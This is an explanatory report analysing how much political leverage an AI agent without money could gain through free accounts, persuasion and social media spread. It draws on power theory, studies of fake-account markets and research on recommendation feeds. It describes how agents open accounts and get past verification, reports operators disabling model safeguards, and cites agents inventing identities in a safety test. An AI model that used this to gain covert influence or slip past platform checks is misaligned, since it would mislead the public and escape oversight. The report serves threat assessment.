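# How much power an AI could gain through persuasion and social media without paying anyone

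## What it means for an AI to gain power without paying

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with software, such as opening web pages, filling in forms and posting messages, with little human direction. Much of what an agent might do costs money, such as renting servers or buying advertising, but writing to people is mostly free. Social networks, forums and email services offer free accounts, and anyone with an account can publish, send messages and collect followers. Unpaid influence is the influence an agent gains in these ways, without paying or being paid. How much influence an agent could gain this way is an open question.

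An AI agent might have internet access and a model to run on, but no money, payment card or legal identity. Somebody pays for its chips and electricity, but the agent cannot spend that money. If it were trying to stop a town council from approving a new warehouse, it could not donate to a candidate, hire a lobbyist or buy an advertisement, but it could write to residents for as many hours a day as its computer stayed on. Whether that would give it any power over the council depends partly on what power means.

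### Three accounts of power

*The Concept of Power*, a 1957 paper by the political scientist Robert Dahl, gives the definition that is still the easiest to work with. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl's example is a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right. He has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends the same traffic down a side street does have power.

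Dahl turned this into a subtraction. Take the probability that B acts when A does something, and subtract the probability that B acts when A does not:

M = P(B acts, given A's move) − P(B acts, given no move by A)

If the US Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the President and 0.1 without one, the President's power in that matter, M, is 0.3. Dahl also imagined a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. An agent without money is mostly limited to polite requests, because it has no grades to withhold or wages to offer. Its power therefore depends on whether asking, arguing and befriending can change the odds by themselves.

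Dahl noted that the measure M does not depend on A's intent, so one can estimate an AI agent's power without settling whether software has intentions. Dahl also limited the definition to relations among people, mainly to keep the subject manageable. Putting an AI agent in A's place extends the definition only for A, since B is still a person or an institution.

Bertrand Russell's *Power* (1938) argues that calling opinion the ultimate power in social affairs is "only a half-truth", because it leaves out the forces that produce opinion. The chapter *Power Over Opinion* describes a sequence in which persuasion wins over a minority, force then exposes everyone else to the right propaganda, and eventually most people believe sincerely, so the force becomes unnecessary. Russell says the Quakers never got beyond persuasion, but the Catholic Church completed the sequence. It persuaded for three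 centuries, captured the Roman state under Constantine and then converted most of the remaining pagans with the state's help.

On this account, an AI agent without money resembles the Quakers, except that it can keep going for much longer. That persistence helps somewhat, because Russell also held that the powerful influence belief through repetition, which takes software little effort. But he had in mind churches and states, which already had an audience, whereas an agent with twenty new accounts can repeat its message all day without reaching anyone.

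The sociologist Steven Lukes (2012) sorts theories of power by how much of it they can detect. The simplest measures power by who wins open conflicts. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that power also works by keeping grievances off the agenda, so that no open conflict takes place. Lukes also counts shaping what people want as a form of power. One example is women in India who depend heavily on male relatives, lack the chance to learn skills that men learn, and regard all this as natural. Because they don't complain, a study of open disputes would find no power at work.

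Lukes admits that when nobody objects, it is hard for an observer to tell whether consent is genuine or the product of power. The same difficulty would arise if a chatbot's user came to share its apparent enthusiasms over some months. The user would probably say they had simply changed their mind. A comparison group helps, because it shows what similar people came to think without the chatbot, but getting one requires an experiment.

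These accounts need not be rivals. The political scientist David Baldwin argues that the famous quarrel had little to do with Dahl's abstract concept, noting that Bachrach and Baratz never cite the 1957 paper. If that is right, then setting an agenda and shaping desires are further ways for A to change what B does, and the subtraction can in principle cover them too. Leverage has the same broad sense. It is the ability to get people or institutions to do something they would not otherwise have done, whether or not it leaves them worse off. Lukes, by contrast, reserves "power over" others for effects that harm their interests. If the agent's letters stop the warehouse, that counts as leverage even if the warehouse was a bad idea.

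### Capability is not yet power

A model can write superbly and have no power in any of these senses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize this gap in their essay AI as Normal Technology. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide the "slippery" idea of intelligence into capability, which is roughly what a system can do when given a task, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. A long causal chain connects capability to power, and many of the limits along it lie outside the AI system, so a better model does not remove them. For the agent in the warehouse case, these limits would include the platform's rules, the hours in a resident's day and the number of seats on the council.

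Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, objected that evolution gives no reason to think human ability is near the maximum. They answered that biology never fixed human ability, which grows with people's tools, including AI. Either way, the prediction covers only acts against self-interest, and a great deal of politics consists of acts that harm nobody's interests much, such as a resident spending ten minutes on a letter about a warehouse.

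In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith credits human power over the environment to cognitive abilities such as planning, communicating and cooperating, and argues that humans are nowhere near a hard limit on these abilities. Arguments that a very persuasive AI could become very powerful start from roughly this claim. But Carlsmith is describing what humans can do collectively, with inherited culture and technology, and a lone agent with a free email address is not in that position. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. That definition counts the power Stalin had through a party and a state as intelligence.

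Persuasive capability may still turn into power, but a high score on a persuasion test is evidence only about the capability. Evidence about power has to come from what people went on to do.

### Why payment checks do not come into it

A payment check is any control that a bank, card company, seller or payment service applies before money moves. A bank asks a new customer for proof of identity. A card company compares a purchase with the holder's usual spending and may block it, and an online shop may ask the buyer to confirm a code on their phone. Any of these could stop the moneyless agent, which has no passport or card. But purchases and transfers trigger these checks, and the agent makes neither. Opening a free account, posting about lorry traffic and answering a resident's message involve no bank or seller. These activities are instead subject to platform moderation, which consists of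 the rules, detection systems and removals that an online service uses to limit accounts and content. Moderation relies on quite different signals from payment checks.

### Five steps from an account to leverage

Opening accounts is only the first step. The agent also has to keep them and achieve reach, which here means that real people see its posts. Followers and views from bots do not count. Some of the people reached have to change their minds, and some of those who do have to act on it. The agent has leverage only when those actions change a decision-maker's choice.

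Each step passes on a fraction of what came before, so the fractions multiply. In an invented example for the warehouse, the agent opens 100 accounts and 20 survive. Each surviving account reaches 1,000 different residents, or 20,000 in all. Two percent of them, or 400 people, change their view, and one in twenty of those writes to the council, which makes 20 letters. If 20 letters raise the chance of a rejection from 0.30 to 0.32, the agent's power over the council, by Dahl's subtraction, is 0.02.

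| Invented case | Surviving accounts | People reached per account | Share who change their view | Share of those who write | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 20 |
| Ten times the accounts | 200 | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 200 |
| Posts hardly spread | 20 | 10 | 2% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Posts hardly spread, but convince every reader | 20 | 10 | 100% | 5% | 10 |

In the bottom row, an agent that convinces every reader, which no human campaigner has ever managed, still gets half as many letters as a mediocre persuader whose posts spread widely. The second row's estimate is too high because it requires 200,000 residents, and in a town of 25,000 the extra accounts would mostly reach the same people again.

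The figures must also exclude what would have happened without the agent. If 15 of the 20 letter writers would have written anyway, the agent persuaded only five. Persuasion experiments make this correction by reporting a persuasion effect, the average difference in attitude between people who saw a message and a comparison group.

Multiplying the steps together simplifies real campaigns, because one step can affect another. Twenty accounts that seem to agree give the impression that many independent people think alike, which may make each post more convincing. Some readers also have more influence than others. One councillor among them could matter more than all 20 letters, so an average can badly understate the effect of a lucky or well-aimed message. Even so, a councillor who never sees the message cannot act on it. Dahl stated this as a general condition of power, that A has no power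 over B without some connection between them.

Belief is the easiest step for a campaign to bypass. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, report that Russian influence operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about. (An influence operation is a coordinated and deceptive effort to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it.) Researchers at Clemson University tracked how fabricated stories about Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spread by a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516, moved through social media and into Google searches. A person who searches for a rumour need not believe it. This is close to the agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described, although they had in mind keeping topics off the agenda rather than adding them. In the warehouse case, a false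 story about lorry routes might convince hardly anyone and still take up half the council meeting. However, Storm-1516 is a Russian campaign, so its success is little evidence of what an agent could do without such a campaign behind it.

### Who is directing the agent

Who chose the aim makes a large difference. Most of the published evidence concerns people who use AI as a tool. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, who used it to mass-produce articles. People set the goals in both examples. According to DiResta, AI can raise the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but whether they influence public opinion remains in question.

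Evidence on agents launched by a sponsor is newer and much more limited. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported for The New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents from Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts, with minimal human interaction. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop models from creating fake accounts. The report, which relies on security researchers and unnamed US officials, is good evidence that agents can carry out the first step of the chain on their own. However, the campaigns were "crude", and opening accounts and posting from them falls far short of changing what people do.

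The remaining possibility is an agent that pursues aims nobody gave it, perhaps because its training went wrong or because it drifted from its original task. Neither the propagandists' use of Claude nor the sponsored networks are evidence of such an agent, and what we can say about it is mostly shaky inference from those two cases. Governments have money, even when their agents post for free. They can rent more servers, buy phone numbers when a platform requires them, and pay staff to notice when a campaign is failing. An agent with the same skills but none of that backing would presumably do worse, at least at first. But it would have no sponsor for investigators to trace or for a government to sanction.

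## What is free online and what still costs money

An agent with no sponsor can use only what is free and what its operator already pays for. It needs the six things below before it can post anything.

| What the agent needs | Is it free? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A running model | Only in small amounts | The operator, or a company that offers limited free use |
| An internet connection | No | Whoever owns the computer |
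| An email address | Yes | The email provider |
| A phone number | Only if a person lends one | That person, or a buyer of phone verifications |
| An account | Yes, on the large platforms | The platform, mostly out of advertising |
| Posting access | Yes through a web page, but not always through official channels for software | The platform or the operator |

The more an agent does, the more its model costs to run. Companies that host models usually charge for the text a model reads and writes, beyond any free allowance. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, has no such charge, but it needs suitable chips and electricity. Reading costs money too, so an agent that reads a hundred replies before answering one costs far more to run than an agent that posts on a schedule.

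Pictures add little to the cost. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) found that €10 buys thousands of AI-generated images, at less than a cent each, or hundreds of videos.

### Who pays when the agent does not

Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, needed no money of their own, but people had set them up and presumably paid for their models. Euronews (2026) reported that the security company Wiz found the site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. According to Good Morning America, an agent could join only if a human operator instructed it to, and a researcher who studied the site put the number of agents that had posted in the tens of thousands.

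An agent can therefore pay nothing while someone else pays for its activity. This matters most when an agent posts without its operator's approval. It can use the operator's computing time without buying anything, but someone may still notice the usage on a bill.

### Tests of whether software can run accounts

In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, a team led from the University of Notre Dame, tested how well eight platforms enforced their own rules on bots. They opened accounts by hand on X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn, using free Gmail addresses with invented names and birthdays. A script then logged in through each platform's ordinary web page and posted material, most of it generated by OpenAI's models.

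The script eventually posted on all eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth lasted, and Threads once asked for a phone number. The researchers checked the posts until the end of July 2024 and found that no platform had flagged or removed them.

The platforms had little reason to object to these bots, which weakens the evidence. Most posts contained only the word "test", the bots never replied to anyone or liked anything, and the Reddit bot posted in a private forum that the researchers had created. People also opened the accounts and wrote the script, so the study is about AI as a tool.

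Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran a harder test between September and November 2025. They opened four accounts on each of seven platforms. Facebook blocked the new accounts, YouTube required an extra phone check and Bluesky put up no obstacle. They also automated sign-up, which the Notre Dame team had not tried. This worked on TikTok and YouTube, and with more effort on X and Instagram. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately, and the team could not automate sign-up on the Russian network VKontakte at all. The automated sign-ups relied on commercial verification services, so they don't show what an agent could do without money. Such attempts are very common. TikTok's US business blocked nearly 65 million spam sign-ups in the second quarter of 2026, according to *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026).

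In both studies, a person decided that the accounts should exist. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the agents made that decision themselves. They invented identities and opened several accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* and Defense One's *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (2026). The agents were pursuing a task the researchers had set, not aims of their own, but the test suggests that an agent can open free accounts without being specifically told to.

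### The price of a fake account

Most platforms confirm a new account by texting a code to a phone number. A person has only one or two numbers, so anyone who wants many accounts has to get more. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards or virtual numbers sell the use of a number for a single verification.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks these vendors' daily prices across more than 500 platforms and nearly 200 countries. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the index. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and took prices from a handful of the largest. Those vendors had to publish both their prices and their stock, and their verifications had to be of comparable quality. A script collects the price and the number on offer for each combination of platform and country, and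 the average gives more weight to larger stocks. COTSI therefore records asking prices, not how many verifications people buy.

Prices vary most by country. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo identification rules.

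The differences between platforms are smaller, except for the messaging apps. The table shows COTSI's averages alongside the prices that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found for ready-made accounts in 2025.

| Platform | Average phone verification (COTSI) | Ready-made account (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Meta) | $0.08 | €0.086 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | €0.008 |
| X | $0.10 | €0.013 |
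| TikTok | $0.11 | €0.072 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | no figure |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | no figure |
| YouTube | no figure | €0.067 |
| Bluesky | no figure | €0.116 |
| VKontakte | no figure | €0.715 |

The prices in the two columns are hard to reconcile. A finished Instagram account sells for less than a tenth of the price of the phone check needed to open one, when it should cost more. The two teams sampled different sellers, and the cheapest accounts may be ones that nobody expects to last.

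A vendor can use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so it can recover the card's cost on the popular ones and charge very little for the rest. Virtual numbers cost less than physical SIM cards, but many platforms can now block them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret a high price as a sign that a platform makes fake accounts hard to create.

Prices also depend on demand. The Cambridge team found that prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram. Users of the messaging apps can see which country a number comes from, so a campaign needs local numbers there, but it can use a Facebook account from any country.

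Laws can quickly change the market for account verifications. After Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, although vendors in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

The listed price also doesn't account for failures. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Ready-made accounts can fail too. IntelEye, an Israeli company, bought 10,000 of them for its AI agents and said that only about 1,000 worked, The Jerusalem Post reported in September 2026.

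Even so, the sums are small. In the invented warehouse case, the agent opened 100 accounts. Verifying them at the average US price would cost $26, which almost any human campaigner could afford but the agent could not. The sellers of fake engagement whom Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues studied take mostly cryptocurrency, so customers may never have to deal with a bank, but they still need money.

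### Paying to post and paying for reach

Posting through a web page is free, but X's rules forbid automation that bypasses its API, the official way for software to read and write posts. The API had a free tier until February 2026, when X ended it for everyone except public-service apps and gave active free users a one-time $10 voucher, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026).

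X now charges developers $0.015 for each post made through its API, or $0.20 if the post has a link, and they buy credits in advance. The $10 voucher would cover 666 plain posts or 50 with links. The earlier paid plans had flat rates of $200 and $5,000 (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*), so light users who were already paying now pay less. X charges for the request whether or not anyone sees the post.

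X sells paid verification partly as a way to gain visibility. In October 2025, X Premium cost $3, $8 or $40 a month, depending on the tier, and the check mark came with the $8 tier. Buffer's *Does X Premium Really Boost Your Reach?* (2025) compared 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts. Posts from non-paying accounts typically got fewer than 100 impressions, while those from the $8 tier got about 600 and those from the $40 tier got more than 1,550. The $3 tier made little difference.

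Buffer sells posting tools, and its comparison shows only a correlation. It argues that follower numbers cannot fully explain the gap, but people who pay for Premium may also post more often or more skilfully. Impressions can also exceed the number of people reached, since one person can account for several.

Other evidence points the same way but doesn't establish how large the effect is. *In Bad Faith* (2026) found that, among replies to popular posts by news organisations and government accounts on X, those from verified accounts had an average rank of 32.8, compared with 59.8 for the rest. This advantage may be fairly recent. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that the paid check mark had no effect on exposure in the algorithmic feed on Twitter before it became X.

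Paying for verification on X probably increases distribution, but outsiders can't measure by how much. X has published much of its recommendation code, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the code collects an author's paid-verification status along with other information about each post. X did not publish the weights that would show how much any of this information counts.

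Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on advertisements run from fake accounts they had bought, and received 206,234 views, or nearly 1,600 per euro. The advertisements got only 200 likes, so most viewers probably scrolled past. Still, a non-paying account on X would need more than 2,000 typical posts to get as many views.

### One open account and a thousand fake ones

Suppose an operator lets an agent run one account on X openly, under the operator's own name and phone number. The agent posts ten times a day for 30 days, without links. Someone else runs a thousand fake accounts at the same pace. The prices for verification, posting access and Premium come from the sources above. The image price of one cent each is deliberately high, and the cost of writing a post is assumed. The calculation treats one euro as one dollar, since the difference is too small to matter.

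| Cost | One open account | A thousand fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verifications, bought once | $0 | $111 to $476 |
| Writing the posts, at $0.001 each | $0.30 | $300 |
| One image a day per account, at $0.01 each | $0.30 | $300 |
| X's official posting access | $4.50 | $4,500 |
| X Premium, $8 tier | $8 | $8,000 |
| First month in total | about $13 | about $13,200 to $13,600 |

The range for verifications is based on X's average price of $0.10 and the Cambridge team's success rates of 90% and 21%, assuming vendors don't refund failures.

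The accounts are among the cheapest parts of the network. Most of the money goes on official access and Premium, which a covert operator would probably skip because they leave a record of who paid. Without them, the first month would cost between $700 and $1,100, but every post would break X's automation rules, and each account would initially have the limited reach of a non-paying user. The table leaves out the cost of internet connections, staff and replacements for accounts that X removes.

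An account that is open about being an AI can cost even less on Mastodon, which allows bots that label themselves, describe their purpose and name their owner. An honest agent there needs neither Premium nor a purchased phone number, but it does need an owner it can name.

### How much an agent can have for free

An AI agent can have one account on each of several platforms for free if somebody supplies the model, the internet connection and perhaps a phone number. This gives it a real online presence, about the same as an ordinary person's.

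It is less clear how far an agent could go beyond this without paying. Radivojevic and colleagues estimated that someone could repeat their sign-ups about a hundred times in a few hours, and an agent could easily spend that long. But they opened only a few accounts per platform, and Facebook and YouTube put up more resistance in the 2025 test. It seems plausible that an agent could open a few dozen accounts on the more lenient platforms, but not a thousand, because at that scale it would keep running into phone checks, and the usual way past them is to buy phone numbers.

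Platforms could make it harder to run many free accounts by charging new users a small fee. In October 2023, X began a trial in New Zealand and the Philippines that required new users to verify a phone number and pay $1 a year before they could post. Radivojevic and colleagues thought the fee might reduce large bot networks but were unsure about its effect on individually run bots. A network of 1,000 accounts would cost $1,000 a year. An AI agent without a payment card would need a person to pay for even one account.

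## How posts spread when nobody pays for distribution

An AI agent can publish from a free account, but the account starts with no followers. On most large platforms, whether strangers see its posts depends mainly on a recommendation feed, software that picks and ranks posts for each user. Posts can also spread through followers and private messages, where people's choices matter more than the platform's predictions.

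### How a feed tests a new post

Most feeds work in three stages, according to a guide from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The software collects posts it could show a user, scores each one, and then assembles the feed, adding advertisements and avoiding long runs of posts by the same author. Bekavac and Mayer traced these stages through X's 2025 code and found that X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts each time someone opens the main feed, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers. Models then predict how the user will respond to each post, and filters remove anything too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe.

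That code lowered the scores of posts from accounts a user didn't follow, multiplying them by 0.75 by default, although the live system may have used another number. PPC Land (2026) reported a new release of the code in January, and the version that X (2026) published in May ranks posts from followed and unfollowed accounts with a single model, so the old penalty may no longer apply.

Predictions of this kind work poorly for a new post, because nobody has reacted to it yet. Platforms get around the problem by showing the post to a few people first. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, describe how a Google system does it:

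1. The system reserves a budget of views for new items, which compete only with each other and not with established hits.
2. A model estimates the chance that an item will become "discoverable" after a given number of test views. An item counts as discoverable if the main feed then recommends it at least a minimum number of times.
3. Items that are very likely to succeed get only as many test views as they need, and uncertain ones get the maximum.
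4. Unlikely items get views in proportion to how well people respond, up to the same maximum.

An unpromising post therefore gets a small trial and can get a larger one if viewers respond well. Tech Brew (2020) reported a similar approach at TikTok, which showed each new clip to a small group, showed it to more people only if that group responded well, and then repeated the process. In a simulation in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026), each video starts with about 100 views, the better ones advance to about 500, and only those that keep holding attention spread widely. The researchers chose these numbers for their model, so they are not measurements of TikTok.

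A post's spread also depends on who sees it first. *SocRipple* (2025) describes a design for recommending new videos in which the first viewers are the creator's own connections. The system then looks for people similar to those who liked the video in the past 24 hours. A new account with no connections would get almost no viewers in the first stage, so the system would have few likes to work from in the second.

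Replies can count for more than likes. Documentation that accompanied X's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the original poster engaged with it, according to an analysis by Messing that Bekavac and Mayer cite. Those weights are old, but if X still uses similar ones, an AI agent would benefit because it can answer every reply at any hour.

### Followers and private messages

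A post can spread through followers without first being shown to a test group. An account's followers may see the post, and if one of them shares it, that person's followers may see it too. Each further step requires someone to choose to share it. In a recommendation feed, a viewer can help a video spread just by watching it to the end, without meaning to recommend it.

The sender of a private message chooses who receives it. An agent campaigning against a warehouse could email 500 residents whose addresses it had found. A spam filter might stop the email, but no ranking model would compare it with 1,700 others. The email would reach at most 500 people unless some of them forwarded it. A video about the warehouse could reach a million people or almost nobody, and most of the million would live somewhere else.

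### A simple model of spread

One can describe all three routes roughly with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Suppose s people see a post at the start, and each viewer leads on average to R further viewers. The first round then brings in sR new people, the next sR², and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total approaches a limit:

total reach = s + sR + sR² + … = s/(1 − R)

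Watts and Peretti used this formula in *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (2007) to advise companies on advertising. The table applies it to 1,000 initial viewers.

| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.9 | R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial viewers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New viewers in round 1 | 500 | 900 | 1,100 |
| New viewers in round 2 | 250 | 810 | 1,210 |
| New viewers in round 10 | 1 | 349 | 2,594 |
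| Total after round 10 | 1,999 | 6,862 | 18,531 |
| Final total | 2,000 | 10,000 | No limit in the model |

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the final total by five. When R is 1, every round brings in another 1,000 people. Above 1, each round is larger than the last and the formula no longer applies (for R = 1.1 it gives minus 10,000). Growth has to stop eventually, because R falls below 1 as fewer people are left who haven't seen the post.

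Campaigns rarely achieve an R above 1. A longer version of the article, by Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), reports R for three campaigns that encouraged people to forward a message: 0.041 for a detergent promotion, 0.583 for a gun control petition and 0.769 for a hurricane relief appeal. Seven advertisements on the Huffington Post had R values between about 0.5 and 0.97. The best of them turned 4,073 paid views into 144,161.

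Watts and Peretti concluded that a company doesn't need to go viral, because it can buy a large initial audience. The detergent campaign spread very poorly but still reached about 40,000 extra people, because it began with a mailing list of more than 900,000. An agent without money can't buy that initial audience. If 20 people see its post and each viewer brings in an average of 0.9 new viewers, which is an excellent rate, the post reaches 200 people in total.

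Typical values of R may be much lower than these. Messy Matters' *This Post Won't Go Viral* reports that in six online settings, only 1% to 6% of adoptions happened more than one step from the original source. In the model, the share of people more than one step away is R², so R would be roughly 0.1 to 0.24. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) reports higher values: 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 marriage referendum and 0.90 for links shared in 2010. But those values count retweets rather than viewers, and the data left out every tweet that nobody retweeted, which makes the estimates of R too high.

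The model also treats R as constant, but it varies. In the hurricane appeal, the ratio of each round to the previous one rose to 0.99 in the middle of the campaign and later fell below 0.5. In the detergent campaign, people on the company's mailing list recruited about 0.04 others each, while the people they recruited brought in about 0.14 each. A message from a friend seems to have worked better than one from the company.

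R also depends on who is reading. Gleeson and colleagues found that their data fit a "limited attention" model, in which people who follow more accounts are less likely to retweet any particular post. Because R is an average, a post with an R of 1.1 can still stop spreading if its first few viewers happen to be busy. In a recommendation feed, a small difference in how a video performs can change R sharply. A video that goes from 100 test views to 500 has an R of 5 at that step, while one that narrowly fails the test has an R close to zero. For a new account, the platform largely sets s through the size of the test and R through the rule for passing it.

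### How unequally people share out their attention

A few posts take most of the views, as one would expect when small differences in R produce large differences in reach. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Shorter Is Different*, studied 248 million videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, over the first seven days after upload. The top 0.1% of videos received 58.8% of the views, and the bottom 80% shared 1.6%. These figures exclude videos that nobody watched, so they understate the concentration.

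Views on YouTube are similarly concentrated. In a random sample described in the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), sixteen videos accounted for more than half of all views, only 13% of videos had passed 1,000 views, and 4.9% had none. *TubeStats and TokStats*, by Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), reports that 150 views are enough to put a video ahead of about two thirds of those on YouTube. It also cites Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (2025), who found that attention was considerably more unequal on X than on YouTube.

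Ordinary posts do a little better on TikTok. For *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), Steel, Ruths and colleagues collected nearly every post still available from one hour in April 2024, about 5 million in all. The posts averaged 2,533 views, but the most common count was around 100, and more than half had no comments. The peak near 100 would fit a platform that shows most videos to a small trial audience and then stops, but the study didn't test that explanation. Views are still spread very unevenly among the videos that do get watched. In *SILC* (2026), which used viewing data donated by TikTok users, 20% of 2.65 million videos accounted for 80% of the views.

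Bluesky users can build and choose their own feeds, which might help newcomers. For *Predicting Custom-Feed Returns for New Bluesky Posts*, Wang and Singhal (2026) monitored 5,000 of these feeds. About 9% of 6.7 million new posts appeared near the top of at least one feed within a day and met the study's other criteria. The rest may still have reached their authors' followers.

An AI agent could respond in an obvious way, by posting a great deal. Watts and colleagues thought that a marketer might need dozens or hundreds of campaigns to get one success, partly because nobody can reliably predict which will catch on. In a contest they describe, a roomful of experts failed to pick the most popular of 60 websites. Hundreds of attempts would exhaust a human team, but an agent with 20 accounts, each posting ten times a day, makes 1,000 attempts in five days. If its posts were as good as average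 and succeeded independently of each other, about one would be in the top 0.1% of posts.

Both conditions are doubtful. New accounts lack the followers that average accounts have, and posts by one agent on one subject will tend to fail together. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) provides some direct evidence from the AI agents on Moltbook. The top 1% of accounts there received 97% of the upvotes, although posting was spread far more evenly, so posting a lot did not reliably bring attention, even from other agents. A popular post also has to reach the right people, since a million views in another country would have very little effect on a council vote on a warehouse.

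### One batch of posts, very different results

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation it calls Fish Food, in which people linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, used ChatGPT to write short comments in English. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
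|---|---|---|
| Views | More than 150,000 | 57 |
| Followers of the account | More than 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per follower | About 0.25 | About 0.07 |

The same model wrote the tweets from the same prompt, so writing quality probably explains little of a gap of more than 2,600 to one. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were the more likely cause. But six tweets are a very small sample, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. The tweets were worded differently, and the accounts may also have differed in age, reputation or paid verification. X's view counts also don't show how many different people saw each tweet.

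Even with those doubts, the comparison suggests that an agent with no followers would struggle to spread its posts, even if it writes well. The evidence also comes from people using AI as a tool, who had accounts with large audiences available. An agent starting from nothing would have been in the position of the account with 827 followers, or worse.

The result might be less lopsided on TikTok. TikTok (2023) says that follower counts and past successes are not direct factors in its recommendations, although accounts with more followers tend to get more views. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) also describes reach there as only loosely tied to follower count. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary creators had a better chance of a hit on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, a Chinese platform for longer videos. An agent without money would probably do better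 with short videos than with posts on X, but any single video would still have poor odds of becoming a hit.

### AI content that did reach people

Social media feeds have already shown AI-generated material to very large audiences. In an early study from 2024, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein examined more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Spammers and scammers ran many of the pages, apparently for profit or attention rather than politics. Facebook's feed recommended the images to people who didn't follow the pages, and many commenters seemed not to realise the images were artificial. One image got about 40 million views and was among the most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

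That study covers an older version of Facebook and older image generators. It established that a feed would spread AI images widely if people reacted to them. But the researchers chose pages that used these images heavily, so we can't use the study to estimate how often an AI image succeeds.

Later measurements of AI-generated content depend heavily on what is counted. Steel and colleagues collected TikTok posts across a full day in April 2024 and found that 0.5% carried a label for AI-generated content. They also found unlabeled AI content, so the true share was higher. In 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that about 21% of the first 500 short videos it received were AI-generated. The two figures come from different platforms and dates, and the first is a share of uploads while the second is a share of what a new user was shown. Kapwing's test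 also used only one account.

The research group AI Forensics reported in late 2025 that 354 TikTok accounts devoted to AI content had published about 43,000 posts and collected 4.5 billion views. That is about 100,000 views per post, roughly 40 times the average in Steel and colleagues' sample. But the group was looking for prolific AI accounts, and successful accounts are the easiest to find. None of these measurements separates posts by people using AI tools from posts by agents acting without direction. They suggest that AI-made posts can reach large audiences, but they don't show that an agent could reach them at will.

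### Borrowing someone else's audience

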